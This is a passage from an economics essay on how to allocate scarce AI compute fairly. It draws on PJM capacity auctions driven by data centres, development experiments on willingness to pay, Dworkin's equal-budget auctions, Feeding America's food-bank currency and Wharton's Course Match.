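| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The last column comes from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers. S&P Global (2026) cites the figure for the first auction. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports the figure for the latest auction and a total of $29.4 billion for all four, or 46% of their cost.

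Data centers' share fell from nearly two-thirds to 38%, mainly because a cap limited how far they could push up the price. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, includes the monitor's estimates for the middle two auctions. Large new loads, mostly data centers, raised the cost of the December 2025 auction by 65.5% and would have raised it by 283% without the cap.

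In the first three auctions, the new loads raised costs by 174%, 82% and 66%, but PJM bought only 1.7%, 0.7% and 1.0% more capacity. Nearly every available plant was already in the auction, so most of the extra money went to existing plants, as in the example with four generators. The last two auctions also left PJM more than 6,500 MW short of its reliability standard, so it will have thinner reserves, though blackouts aren't certain.

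Many of the data centers have not been built yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) summarises an analysis by the monitor, which found that forecasts of unbuilt data centers had raised capacity prices by 61%, while those already built or committed had raised them by 4%. Customers may therefore be paying to reserve power for data centers that will never be completed.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's own model of the grid cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing model. Their explanation is compatible with the one that blames data centers, because a badly drawn demand curve would make any increase in the demand forecast more expensive.

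### Who pays

Electricity suppliers pay PJM for capacity based on their customers' demand at peak times, and pass the cost on. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity, all bought at the auction price, the annual charge is about $32 when the price is $28.92 per megawatt-day and $356 when it is $325. Suppliers with their own plants or long-term contracts avoid some of this increase. In New Jersey, average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

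An extra $324 a year is more than 3% of Ana's income. If Ben needs twice as much capacity, he pays an extra $648, or about 0.6% of his income. Neither can respond by bidding less, and people can't easily do without electricity.

The same price barely affects an AI company's costs. An advanced AI chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for one chip costs less than 3 cents an hour, while the chip might rent for about $10 an hour. Even a much higher capacity price would give the company little reason to use less electricity, so more of the reduction would have to come from households. In an auction between them, the company would win nearly every time, and economists would call the result efficient.

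### The cap, and plans for data centers to bring their own supply

In December 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint that PJM's auctions were producing unreasonable prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, accepted a settlement that kept prices between about $175 and about $325 for two auctions. In April 2026, it extended both limits to two more auctions. The second of these is due this month, and PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) confirms that the cap will apply.

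The monitor estimated that without the cap, the July 2025 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more and the December auction $9.9 billion more, according to Utility Dive. The cap reduces what everyone pays, including data centers, but doesn't change who caused the shortage.

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that they could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own new generation. Under his proposal, PJM would hold a separate auction for 15-year contracts for those that can't. Other customers would no longer pay for the data centers' uncertain forecasts.

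In July, PJM's board proposed a less strict plan. PJM would buy about 6,800 MW from new sources at prices fixed for 15 years and assign the cost to areas where demand is growing. From June 2027, new large loads without matching supply could still connect, but PJM would have them cut off before other customers in a shortage. Data centers would have to either pay for new supply or accept less reliable service.

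FERC approved only some of the purchase plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, FERC rejected most of the plan for cutting off large loads, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that PJM might need to buy only 630 MW, according to analysts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The size of the drop suggests the monitor was right to distrust the earlier forecasts.

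If PJM ran short of power, it would decide where to cut supply based on the engineering of the grid, not on who would pay most. Lahvis and colleagues explain that PJM has always directed emergency cuts to substations and zones on this basis, whatever contracts the customers there have signed. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page describes a federal emergency order that let PJM require data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort during a cold spell in January 2026.

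### Where societies override the price

Few people object when an auction determines whether a gas plant or an oil plant runs, but governments step in when the resulting price would determine whether a family can heat its home. Britain has capped household energy rates since 2019. California gives low-income households roughly a third off their electricity bills, and some places have lifeline tariffs, which make the first units each month cheap or free. Most US states also restrict disconnections for nonpayment during dangerous weather.

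These rules protect only a basic amount of electricity. A lifeline tariff covers enough to run a refrigerator and some lights, and the household pays the normal rate for anything beyond that. Texas still lets factories and data centers buy at wholesale prices. Governments seem to distinguish between kinds of customers and between a person's first units and later ones, while a sum of bids counts every dollar equally. Compute might need a similar distinction if people come to depend on it for medical advice or dealing with officials.

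### Whether caps make shortages worse

Economists commonly reply that a cap lowers the price without addressing the scarcity behind it. High prices encourage people to use less and investors to build more capacity, and a cap weakens both incentives. Many economists would rather leave the price alone and give Ana a fixed credit of $324 on her bill. She could still afford her electricity, and she would save the full price of every unit she didn't use.

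In the summer of 2000, San Diego households were among the first in California to pay rates tied to the wholesale market, and their prices roughly doubled. The economists Peter Reiss and Matthew White found that the average household cut its use by about 13% in roughly two months. The state then capped the rate, and consumption rebounded. Households can respond to prices, but the study doesn't show which of them gave up luxuries and which gave up air conditioning they needed.

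The evidence on how the cap affects construction of new plants is less clear. PJM warns that a cap below its normal demand curve can reduce investment. It estimates that a new gas plant needs between $663 and $813 per megawatt-day in its first year, about twice the cap or more. But a plant also earns money from selling electricity. The consultancy Brattle's estimates of what a plant needs beyond those earnings range from under $200 to more than $500, so the cap might be high enough for some plants and too low for others.

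PJM also simulated the July 2026 auction without the cap. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM got only 77 MW more capacity, at about $173 million per extra megawatt. The simulation used the offers sellers had made in the auction, so it can't show how many new plants investors would have proposed over several years if they had expected higher prices.

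Other obstacles would have slowed those investors anyway. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study in which new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get through PJM's connection process, and gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs. A capacity auction also guarantees a price for only one year, while a plant has to earn back its cost over decades, so one very high price is not much use to an investor who expects it to fall or politicians to cap it.

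PJM calls this last problem a "credibility trap". When prices rise high enough to attract investment, voters get angry, politicians step in, and investors then trust the next high price less. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" in Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*. She said the current system was bringing neither new capacity nor more willingness to cut demand. The July 2026 results fit her description, as new and expanded plants added only 525 MW and customers' offers to reduce their use fell slightly.

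The trap arises partly because all suppliers receive the same price. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, projected that only 7% of $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply. Offering long contracts only to new plants would avoid paying existing plants a scarcity price, but customers would risk paying for plants they turn out not to need.

Flexible data centers could also reduce the need for new plants. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman that connecting data centers on condition that they cut their power use when asked would save $15–16 billion a year, compared with guaranteeing them full supply. A data center can move some of its work to another hour or region, which a family heating its home cannot do.

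A cap on the price of compute would involve a similar trade-off, because it would give people less reason to leave less urgent work until night and, over several years, could discourage companies from building more capacity. Meta could instead leave the auction price uncapped and set aside some compute for people who can't pay it, much as a lifeline tariff does with electricity.

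## Do those who pay more benefit more?

A bid depends on what a dollar is worth to the bidder as well as on the expected benefit, so only evidence from outside an auction can show whether people who pay more benefit more. Development economists have tested this with health products. Aid organisations have long disagreed about whether to give these products away or charge a small price. Supporters of charging argue that a price keeps them from going to people who don't need them or won't use them. To test this claim, the economists offered the products at random prices and later visited the buyers at home.

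### Price and need

Insecticide-treated bed nets protect against malaria, which is especially dangerous for pregnant women and young children. *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) reports an experiment at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. Five clinics gave nets away, eleven charged 10, 20 or 40 shillings per net, and four offered no nets, for comparison. Even the highest price, about 60 cents, was a tenth of what a net cost.

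Almost every woman took a net when it was free. About 92% bought one at 10 shillings and 82% at 20, but only about 40% did at 40. To see whether the women who still bought nets at higher prices were those at greatest risk, Cohen and Dupas tested women's blood for anaemia, a common result of repeated malaria. At the comparison clinics, 69% of women were at least moderately anaemic. Buyers were no more likely to be anaemic than these women at any price, so charging 40 shillings mainly left most anaemic women without a net.

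Women who got free nets were healthier than the buyers. Cohen and Dupas suspect this is because the free nets drew women back to the clinic early, while the iron supplements from their previous visit were still working. The difference could also suggest that prices do select people in greater need.

The evidence on the highest price, 40 shillings, is thin because Cohen and Dupas surveyed only 28 women who paid it. These buyers were more likely to be literate than other patients and had spent more on transport to the clinic. Cohen and Dupas take this as a hint that wealth partly determined who bought at this price. They also think many women who didn't buy a net lacked cash or credit, since the nets were well known and very useful.

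### Price and use

A price could still prevent waste if it deterred people who would not use the net. There was no clear sign of this in Kenya. When researchers visited 226 women at home, 62% said they were using their nets, and the share did not rise steadily with the price. Because so few women bought nets at 40 shillings, only 15% of patients at clinics charging that price ended up using one, compared with 65% where nets were free.

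*Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2007) found that households in Lusaka, Zambia, that were willing to pay more for Clorin, a chlorine solution, were more likely to use it. A 25-cent bottle disinfects about a month's drinking water for a family of six. Sellers visited about 1,000 households and offered each a bottle at a random price between 300 kwacha and the usual shop price of 800. Anyone who agreed to buy then received a surprise discount, also random. The researchers could therefore compare households that had agreed to different prices but paid the same amount. Any difference in use would come from differences between those households, not from a wish to get their money's worth after paying more.

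Two weeks later, the researchers asked households about Clorin and tested their water for chlorine. Each 100-kwacha increase in the offer price reduced the share of households that bought Clorin by 7 percentage points, but raised the share of buyers who used it in their drinking water by 3 to 4 points. Willingness to pay also predicted use much better than household characteristics such as education and possessions did. This supports Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge.

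But the households that would use Clorin in their drinking water were not necessarily those that needed it most. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that households with a pregnant woman or more young children would pay more, though they had not designed their survey to measure need well. Few of the buyers who didn't treat their drinking water wasted the product, since people also use Clorin to wash clothes and clean toilets. A 10% price increase raised the share of buyers who drank treated water by 3% to 4%, but it reduced the number of buyers by about 6%, so the number of households drinking treated water fell by 2% to 3%.

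### Bids and health

The most direct test compared people's bids with the benefit they later got. In *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay* (2019), Berry, Fischer and Guiteras offered water filters to 1,265 women in 15 villages in northern Ghana. About half were offered a fixed price. The others used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, in which each woman named the most she would pay and then drew a random price from a cup. If the price was no higher than her bid, she bought the filter at that price; otherwise she could not buy one. As in a second-price auction, her bid affected whether she bought but not the price she paid, so she had no reason to misstate it.

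The random draw also let the researchers measure benefit. Suppose two women both bid 4 cedis, and one draws a price of 3 and the other a price of 5. Luck alone determines that the first gets a filter and the second doesn't. By comparing many such women, the researchers could estimate how much the filter helped the children of people who bid about 4 cedis, and do the same for lower and higher bids.

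The median bid was 2.5 cedis, or about $1.80, for a filter that cost about $15 to make and deliver. Before the sale, 21% of young children had recently had diarrhoea. After a month, the filter had reduced that share by about 7 percentage points, and the children of high bidders had not clearly benefited more than those of low bidders.

When the researchers returned to eight of the villages a year after the sale, the benefit now rose with the bid, at least up to about 4.5 cedis. Among women who had bid less than the median, the filter appeared to have made children's diarrhoea more common. Low bidders were also less likely to have kept using it. Filtered water was ready to drink in 59% of the homes of buyers who had bid 4 cedis, but only 35% of those who had bid 2. Berry and colleagues suggest that some families became less careful in other ways once they had a filter, and stayed that way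 after it stopped working well.

These estimates rely on caregivers' memories and are imprecise, but the difference between the estimated effects at bids of 2 and 4 cedis would be unlikely to arise by chance. This is the best evidence from the three experiments that willingness to pay tracks benefit. It supports using bids to rank people within a village by benefit, but not to measure how much each person benefits. Many low bidders paid for a filter that seems to have harmed their children's health, although they may have valued it for other reasons, such as the taste of the water.

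Berry and colleagues also calculated what the bids imply about the value of children's health. Assuming that the benefits seen after a month lasted a year, the median household was willing to pay $1.12 to prevent one case of diarrhoea, or about $3,600 to prevent one child's death. US regulators commonly value an American life at more than $10 million. Ghanaian parents surely don't care thousands of times less about their children. The calculation also assumes that families had enough cash and that they knew what the filter would do, both of which are doubtful.

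Women who bid were 18 percentage points less likely to be willing to buy at 2 cedis than women offered a fixed price. The gap was largest among the most risk-averse women, and 19% of losing bidders said afterwards that they wished they had bid more. An auction could therefore disadvantage cautious people even if its rules give them no reason to bid low.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how easily people could find the money. In Kenya, women needed cash during their clinic visit. Those on their first visit were more sensitive to the price than those returning, perhaps because returning patients knew to bring money. In Zambia, the product was cheaper, and the seller would come back later if a household had no cash at hand. Families in Ghana had two weeks' notice and could borrow until the end of the day. A compute auction that closes within seconds would give the father no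 time to find the money.

Buyers also differed in how well they knew the product. After years of advertising in Kenya, most women probably wanted a net, which left few uninterested people for a price to screen out. In Lusaka, nearly 80% of households had used Clorin before and could judge whether they would use it again. The filter was new to the Ghanaian villages, and many buyers seem to have misjudged how much it would help them. People who bid for compute every day would learn what an hour of it is worth to them, but the father has never researched a rare illness before and may not know.

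The researchers also measured different things. In Kenya they measured anaemia, which indicates need, and in Zambia they measured chlorine in the water, which indicates use. A person benefits only if she both needs a product and uses it. An anaemic woman gets nothing from a net she leaves in its bag, and a family whose water is already clean gets little from Clorin. The two results are therefore compatible, because people may know whether they will use a product even if those who need it most can't pay more for it.

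All three experiments compared poor people with other poor people. A dollar is worth roughly the same to neighbouring families in a Ghanaian village, so their bids had a good chance of reflecting how much each would benefit. Bids should reflect benefit less well in an auction open to both Ghanaian villagers and Californian professionals.

### A medicine whose patients could not pay

Purchasing power also affects which goods companies make at all. Eflornithine is a drug for sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is almost always fatal without treatment. US regulators approved it in 1990. Its manufacturer stopped production in 1995 because the drug, which treated patients in Africa, made no profit, according to MSF's *Supply of sleeping sickness drugs confirmed*, a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. (*The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* gives the date as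 1999.)

The remaining option for patients in the late stage of the disease was melarsoprol, a drug containing arsenic. *Sleeping Sickness at the Crossroads* reports that between 2% and 10% of patients died during treatment, when there were about 300,000 suspected cases in 19 countries. *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* recounts that MSF and the World Health Organization looked for another company to make eflornithine and failed to find one. Then, in 2000, Bristol-Myers Squibb began selling an eflornithine cream that reduces women's facial hair, at $54 a tube.

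In 2001, the manufacturer's successor, Aventis, agreed to donate enough eflornithine and two other drugs to meet global need for five years. MSF put the value at $5 million a year. Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for part of the first year's eflornithine. Campaigners had pressed the companies for years, and the cream gave them an embarrassing comparison to publicise, so sales of the cream alone do not explain the donation.

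Companies could have made both the cream and the medicine, so the cream didn't take medicine away from patients. But customers who wanted less facial hair could pay enough to make production worthwhile, and people dying of sleeping sickness could not. A compute seller faces similar choices before any auction, such as whether to improve its models in a language whose speakers have little money.

### AI use and income

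For AI, the most detailed public data measure how much people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index based on samples of Claude conversations. The index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that this ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

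Anthropic found that, across countries, 1% higher GDP per person went with 0.7% higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that income still explained much of the difference in use between countries.

Gaps in Claude use between US states were narrowing, and if the trend continued, use per person would be equal across states in two to five years. Jobs also mattered, since states with more computer and mathematical workers used Claude more. Utah nearly matched Washington DC in use per person, although its average income is much lower. These are state averages, so they can't show whether poorer people use AI less than their richer neighbours.

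Other chatbots may be spreading differently from Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and others, 2025) found that ChatGPT had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025 and was growing faster in lower-income countries. Its free version probably helped.

Use data can show that access is unequal, and they suggest that most bids in a global compute auction would come from rich countries, but they can't show that a Nigerian would benefit only a twenty-third as much as a Singaporean. Richer countries also have better internet connections and more office work, and AI models tend to work best in widely used languages such as English. Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but Anthropic (2026) found that rates of coursework use were highest in the poorest countries and rates of personal use were highest in rich ones. An hour of tutoring may matter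 more where teachers are scarce, but the index would count it the same as an hour of planning a holiday.

Spending is even harder to interpret than use. Muse's $20 monthly plan would cost Ana 2.4% of her income and Ben 0.24%. If it helped each of them as much as a 1% raise would, only Ben would subscribe.

### What people would accept to give AI up

Many people use AI for free, so what they pay is a poor measure of what it is worth to them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson instead asked Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in return for various sums. In 2025, they estimated that users would want $98 on average, several times the price of a typical monthly subscription. That comes to about $97 billion a year for all 82 million users.

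The method has an advantage over bidding, because a person's bank balance doesn't limit how much she can ask for. But the answers still depend on income, as estimates of the value of lost load do. If losing AI hurt Ana and Ben equally, Ben would ask for about ten times as much as Ana. The estimate also covers only existing users, so it leaves out anyone who can't yet get the service.

Asking people about their lives is a way to study the benefits of AI without putting a price on them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) introduced a survey on how people think AI is changing their work and what they would ideally want from it. Their answers may reveal needs that don't show up in counts of conversations, although people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

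A stronger test would repeat the Ghanaian experiment with compute. Researchers could let people with very different incomes bid for an agent's time, draw the price at random, and compare outcomes for winners and losers who had made the same bid. They would need to measure something other than money, such as whether a student passed a course or a patient got the right diagnosis, because measuring earnings would give more weight to an hour that helped a lawyer bill a client than to one that helped the father understand his daughter's illness.

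## Auctions in a currency that cannot be bought

In a money auction, Ana loses to Ben largely because she has a tenth of his income. One way to remove the effect of income is to give everyone an equal budget in an artificial currency, which people can spend only within one system and can't buy with money. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin, who had disputed Posner's view of wealth as a value, made the best-known argument for equal budgets.

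Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who want to divide its resources equally. Identical shares would not suit them, since one may want land to farm and another a place to fish, and some resources, such as a cow, cannot be divided. So each person gets the same number of clamshells, which have no other use, and bids for whatever they want.

Dworkin judged the result by his envy test, which a division passes if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain why he thought an equal division required an auction. The value of what you take should reflect what other people lose by going without it, and the winner of an auction has to pay more than anyone else would. A money auction also charges winners for what others give up, but it measures that loss by how much money the others can spare, so the father's loss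 counts for only $12. With equal budgets, it would count for whatever share of his budget he was willing to commit.

Dworkin wanted people to start with equal resources and then live with their own choices. He did not aim to make everyone equally satisfied. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of his later book, mentions Amartya Sen's point that men generally grow up expecting more from life than women do, so it takes more resources to satisfy men to the same degree.

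### Prices when everyone has the same income

Economists call the result of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone gets the same budget, and items are priced so that when each person buys the bundle they like best within that budget, demand for each item equals supply.

Suppose a teacher and a student have 100 tokens each, and 5 daytime hours and 10 night-time hours of compute are for sale. The teacher needs answers during lessons, so she values a daytime hour three times as much as a night-time hour. The student's jobs can run at any time. If a daytime hour costs 20 tokens and a night-time hour costs 10, the teacher buys all the daytime hours and the student buys all the night-time hours. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's hours for the same 100 tokens.

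Giving the teacher and the student each half of the daytime hours and half of the night-time hours would also pass the envy test, since their bundles would be identical. But both would be worse off: if a night-time hour counts as one unit, the teacher would get 12.5 units instead of 15, and the student 7.5 instead of 10. Passing the envy test therefore doesn't require an auction, but an auction lets people give up what matters less to them for what matters more.

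### A hundred tokens for two weeks

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each to spend over two weeks, with one block of compute for sale each week. They submit sealed bids for both weeks at the start, and unused tokens expire at the end. Ana has an important exam in the first week, while Ben's second week is a little busier than his first.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's benefit (b) | 0.020 | 0.005 |
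| Ben's benefit (b) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Ana's bid in dollars | $198 | $50 |
| Ben's bid in dollars | $399 | $598 |
| Ana's bid in tokens | 80 | 20 |
| Ben's bid in tokens | 40 | 60 |

If they bid in dollars, Ben wins both weeks, and the combined benefit is 0.010. If they bid in tokens, he can't win both, because Ana bids all 100 of hers and he would need more than 100 to beat her twice. Each can at best win the week that matters more to them. They divide their tokens in proportion to benefit, so Ana wins the first week and Ben the second, and the combined benefit rises to 0.026.

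A bid still depends on the benefit divided by the value of the currency, b/λ. But λ is now the well-being the bidder would gain from one more token in its next-best use, so it depends on her other needs for compute, not on her income. Her bids show how much each task matters to her compared with her other tasks.

They don't show how large her needs are. If Ben's benefit were a hundred times smaller in both weeks, he would still bid 40 and 60. Suppose instead that Ana would gain 0.020 in the first week and 0.015 in the second, while Ben would gain only 0.001 and 0.002. If they divided their tokens in proportion to these gains, Ana would bid 57 and 43, and Ben would bid 33 and 67. Ben would win the second week, although Ana would gain more than seven times as much from the compute. The combined benefit would be 0.022, compared with 0.035 if Ana got both weeks.

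The father would have the same problem if his daughter's illness took months of research, because he would have to spread his tokens over many urgent requests while somebody else bid all of theirs on a whim. Dworkin recognised that equal shares are not enough for people with serious illnesses or disabilities. He proposed compensating them according to the insurance people would have bought if they all had equal budgets and faced the same risks. Another solution is to give more tokens to people with greater needs.

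### Bidding for donated food

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Since 2005 it has auctioned the food to them in a currency of its own, with each food bank's budget based on need. Prendergast (2017), an economist who helped design the auction, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

Before 2005, food banks waited in a queue for food from Feeding America. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its Goal Factor, which is roughly the number of poor people in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refusal counted against it as if it had taken the food. The queue provided about the same number of pounds per poor person everywhere. But food banks got about three-quarters of their food from other donors, and Feeding America didn't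 know what was already in their warehouses, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when that warehouse was full of them.

Charging money would have shown what each food bank wanted, but it would have favoured food banks in wealthy areas because they can raise more. Feeding America instead gave food banks a currency called shares, in proportion to the Goal Factor, which they can't exchange for money. They submit sealed bids twice each weekday for a total of about 50 truckloads, and at midnight Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again by Goal Factor. Winners pay what they bid because the design committee preferred a rule that everybody would understand to the second-price auction Prendergast had argued for.

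The bids showed that food banks valued a pound of cereal about as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mainly because they already had so much produce. Some food banks bought small amounts of expensive food, while others bought large amounts of cheap food. Those with good local supplies left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the rest. Food banks that mostly bought cheap food got 66% more of it, and 10% more of the expensive kind, than they had under the old system.

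The total supply of food also grew. Feeding America had allocated 200 to 220 million pounds a year before the change, and allocated over 50 million more in the first year afterward. EAAMO's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, a summary of Prendergast's more formal study, puts the increase around that time at roughly 100 million pounds. Some of this growth might have happened anyway. The auction's contribution is clearer for the roughly 12 million pounds a year that food banks sell to one another for shares, though some of that food would have reached people without a sale. The summary also estimates that better matching nearly doubled the value of each pound. That estimate relies on a model of food banks' bids, so it reflects what directors thought their food banks needed, not how much the food helped the people who ate it.

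### Protecting the small food banks

Many food bank directors distrusted markets, and one member of the design committee called himself a socialist. Much of the worry was practical, since a large food bank might have an employee who could spend the day bidding, and a small one might not. The committee chose sealed bids, with the food listed at least two hours before the deadline, so that nobody could gain by watching until the last second. Small food banks can bid jointly for a truckload and split it. They can also borrow shares interest-free to buy a popular item, then repay the loan with at least half of their later income.

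About 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 used credit. Only about half of food banks qualify for credit, and among those, the share was nearly a quarter. Food banks could let a Feeding America employee bid for them, but they only did so when a director was on holiday. They could also appeal to a fairness committee for more shares, but none did. According to The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?*, 97% of food banks won at least one load within half a year.

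Prendergast thinks the system worked partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a losing bidder doesn't have to wait long for something similar. Food banks also expect to bid for many years, which makes saving shares worthwhile. Compute also arrives continuously, and many users would bid every week. The father is less like a food bank because he may need a lot of compute only once, for a rare illness, so being able to borrow would help him more than being able to save.

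### Course seats without bidding

The Wharton business school used to have students bid fake money for seats in popular courses. Students had to guess what each seat would cost, and leftover money was worthless, so they had little reason to bid only what a seat was worth to them. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) explains that such auctions can be neither efficient nor fair, although similar auctions with real money can be both.

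Wharton replaced the auction with Course Match, in which students rate each course from 0 to 100 instead of bidding. They can also add or subtract points for pairs of courses, for example if they want one of two similar courses but not both. A computer then looks for prices at which each student gets the best schedule within their budget and no course exceeds its capacity. For about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses, a full search involves solving more than four billion optimisation problems.

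Seats are indivisible, so if budgets are exactly equal, there may be no prices at which demand matches the number of seats. Suppose two students with 5,000 tokens each would both spend everything on the last seat in a course. At any price up to 5,000, both want it, and at a higher price neither can afford it. Wharton therefore adds a small random bonus to each budget, so that a price between the two students' budgets gives the seat to the one with more tokens. For second-year students the bonus is at most 1.6%. In theory, one student may still prefer another's schedule, but would not if the other student lost a single course.

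Students have no reason to lie about their preferences as long as one person's ratings don't affect prices. The theory guarantees this only for very large markets. Budish, Gao and colleagues later studied incentives experimentally in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023). Wharton's students reported being much more satisfied with Course Match than with the old auction, and thought it fairer. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) notes that several business schools have made the same change.

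Course Match in its current form could not run a queue for AI requests, because it takes up to two days to find the prices. A company could use the method to assign blocks of compute a week ahead, but would need a simpler one for requests that must start within seconds.

### Harvard's PDP-1 and other shared computers

Computer scientists tried artificial currencies long before food banks did. In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard University's PDP-1 computer. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) explains that users received different amounts of artificial money depending on how important their projects were, and gradually learned how to bid. The budgets gave some users priority, but even they had to decide which hours mattered most.

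*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes two later systems for researchers. One of them, Mirage, allocated 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Most projects had a baseline budget of 1,000 units, and two local users had 2,000. Individual users' bids for an hour of one sensor ranged over four orders of magnitude, so users distinguished urgent experiments from minor ones. AuYoung and colleagues could not measure how much this helped, because they didn't know what people would have requested under a different system.

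Some users also learned to game the rules, which gave them an advantage even though the artificial currency had removed differences in wealth. One project offered 1,590 units to use 97 sensors for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. A rival won by bidding 130 units for only 40 of those sensors for four hours, or 0.81 per sensor-hour. The first project needed all 97 at once, so its bid failed, and the rival got the other 57 for 6 units. The rival paid an average of 0.35 per sensor-hour for all 97, less than the first project had offered.

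The other system, Bellagio, sold extra processing time on PlanetLab, a research network with more than 800 machines around the world. Researchers already had a free share of every machine, and they placed only 23 bids in the few months before the operators took Bellagio offline. AuYoung and colleagues concluded that the extra time was not worth the trouble of bidding.

### Universal basic compute and equal budgets for agents

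Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in May 2024 that governments might one day provide "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he imagined that everyone would get a share of the compute of a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he gave no further details.

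Altman's idea would give people equal property rather than a currency that money can't buy, because they could resell their slices. If Ana sold her block of compute to Ben for $300, he would end up with it, just as he does in the money auction. But Ana would have chosen to sell, and the money would help her more than the compute. Altman's version would therefore provide actual compensation, while the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that compensation be possible.

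Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose something closer to Dworkin's island in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). Their proposal covers AI agents acting for different people who want the same thing. Each user would get the same starting amount of a virtual currency, which their agent could bid for computing power, priority in a queue, datasets or specialised tools. Large bids might need the user's approval. In one example, two users want the same holiday accommodation. The agent that gives way receives some of the other's currency and can spend it on a request its user cares about more.

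Tomašev and colleagues write that such bidding would channel resources "towards their highest-value uses". This is true only if value means how much a request matters to a user compared with that user's other requests. In the second Ana and Ben example, Ben's minor task would still win the second week. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more skilfully with the same budget, and that people without agents would need to be represented in some other way.

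### Who gets tokens, and how many

Somebody has to decide how much of the currency each bidder gets. Feeding America could use a measure of need that its members already knew, and Harvard could rank projects because it ran the computer. Bellagio gave each institution 100 units for every machine it had contributed, so initial balances ranged from 100 to 2,200, and institutions that could afford more machines could bid more. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues write in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that markets force a community to decide openly whom it wants to favour, which they count as an uncomfortable reality of markets.

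If Meta set the budgets, it would regain some of the power that Zuckerberg wants to avoid. It would decide how many tokens each account gets, but users would still decide how to spend them, using knowledge that Meta lacks. Meta would not have to judge whether the father's question mattered more than an advertising agency's. Equal budgets would leave Meta the least discretion, though it would have to stop people from opening extra accounts to collect extra budgets. Feeding America doesn't have this problem because it has only 210 members.

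Equal budgets are harder to define for firms than for people. If every company got the same budget, the agency could split into a hundred companies to get a hundred budgets. If budgets depended on the number of employees, a large retailer would get more than a small hospital. A single firm can set budgets for its own teams because its managers have authority over all of them, but Meta has no comparable authority over its customers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes an internal market of this kind for computing quotas at Google.

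Meta could give tokens only to people and let them donate some to organisations, as in Altman's example of cancer research. Hospitals would then depend on being popular, and employers might press their staff to hand over tokens. Alternatively, firms could pay money for a separate pool of compute. The father would then not have to bid against them, but Meta would have to decide how many chips to put in each pool.

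### Hoarding and resale

If tokens never expire, some people will save far more than they need and could later buy up the compute in a busy week. With a short expiry, people will spend tokens on trivial tasks at the last minute, and nobody can save for an emergency. Shneidman and colleagues warn that artificial currencies often suffer from hoarding, inflation as new users arrive with fresh budgets, and heavy users running out of currency.

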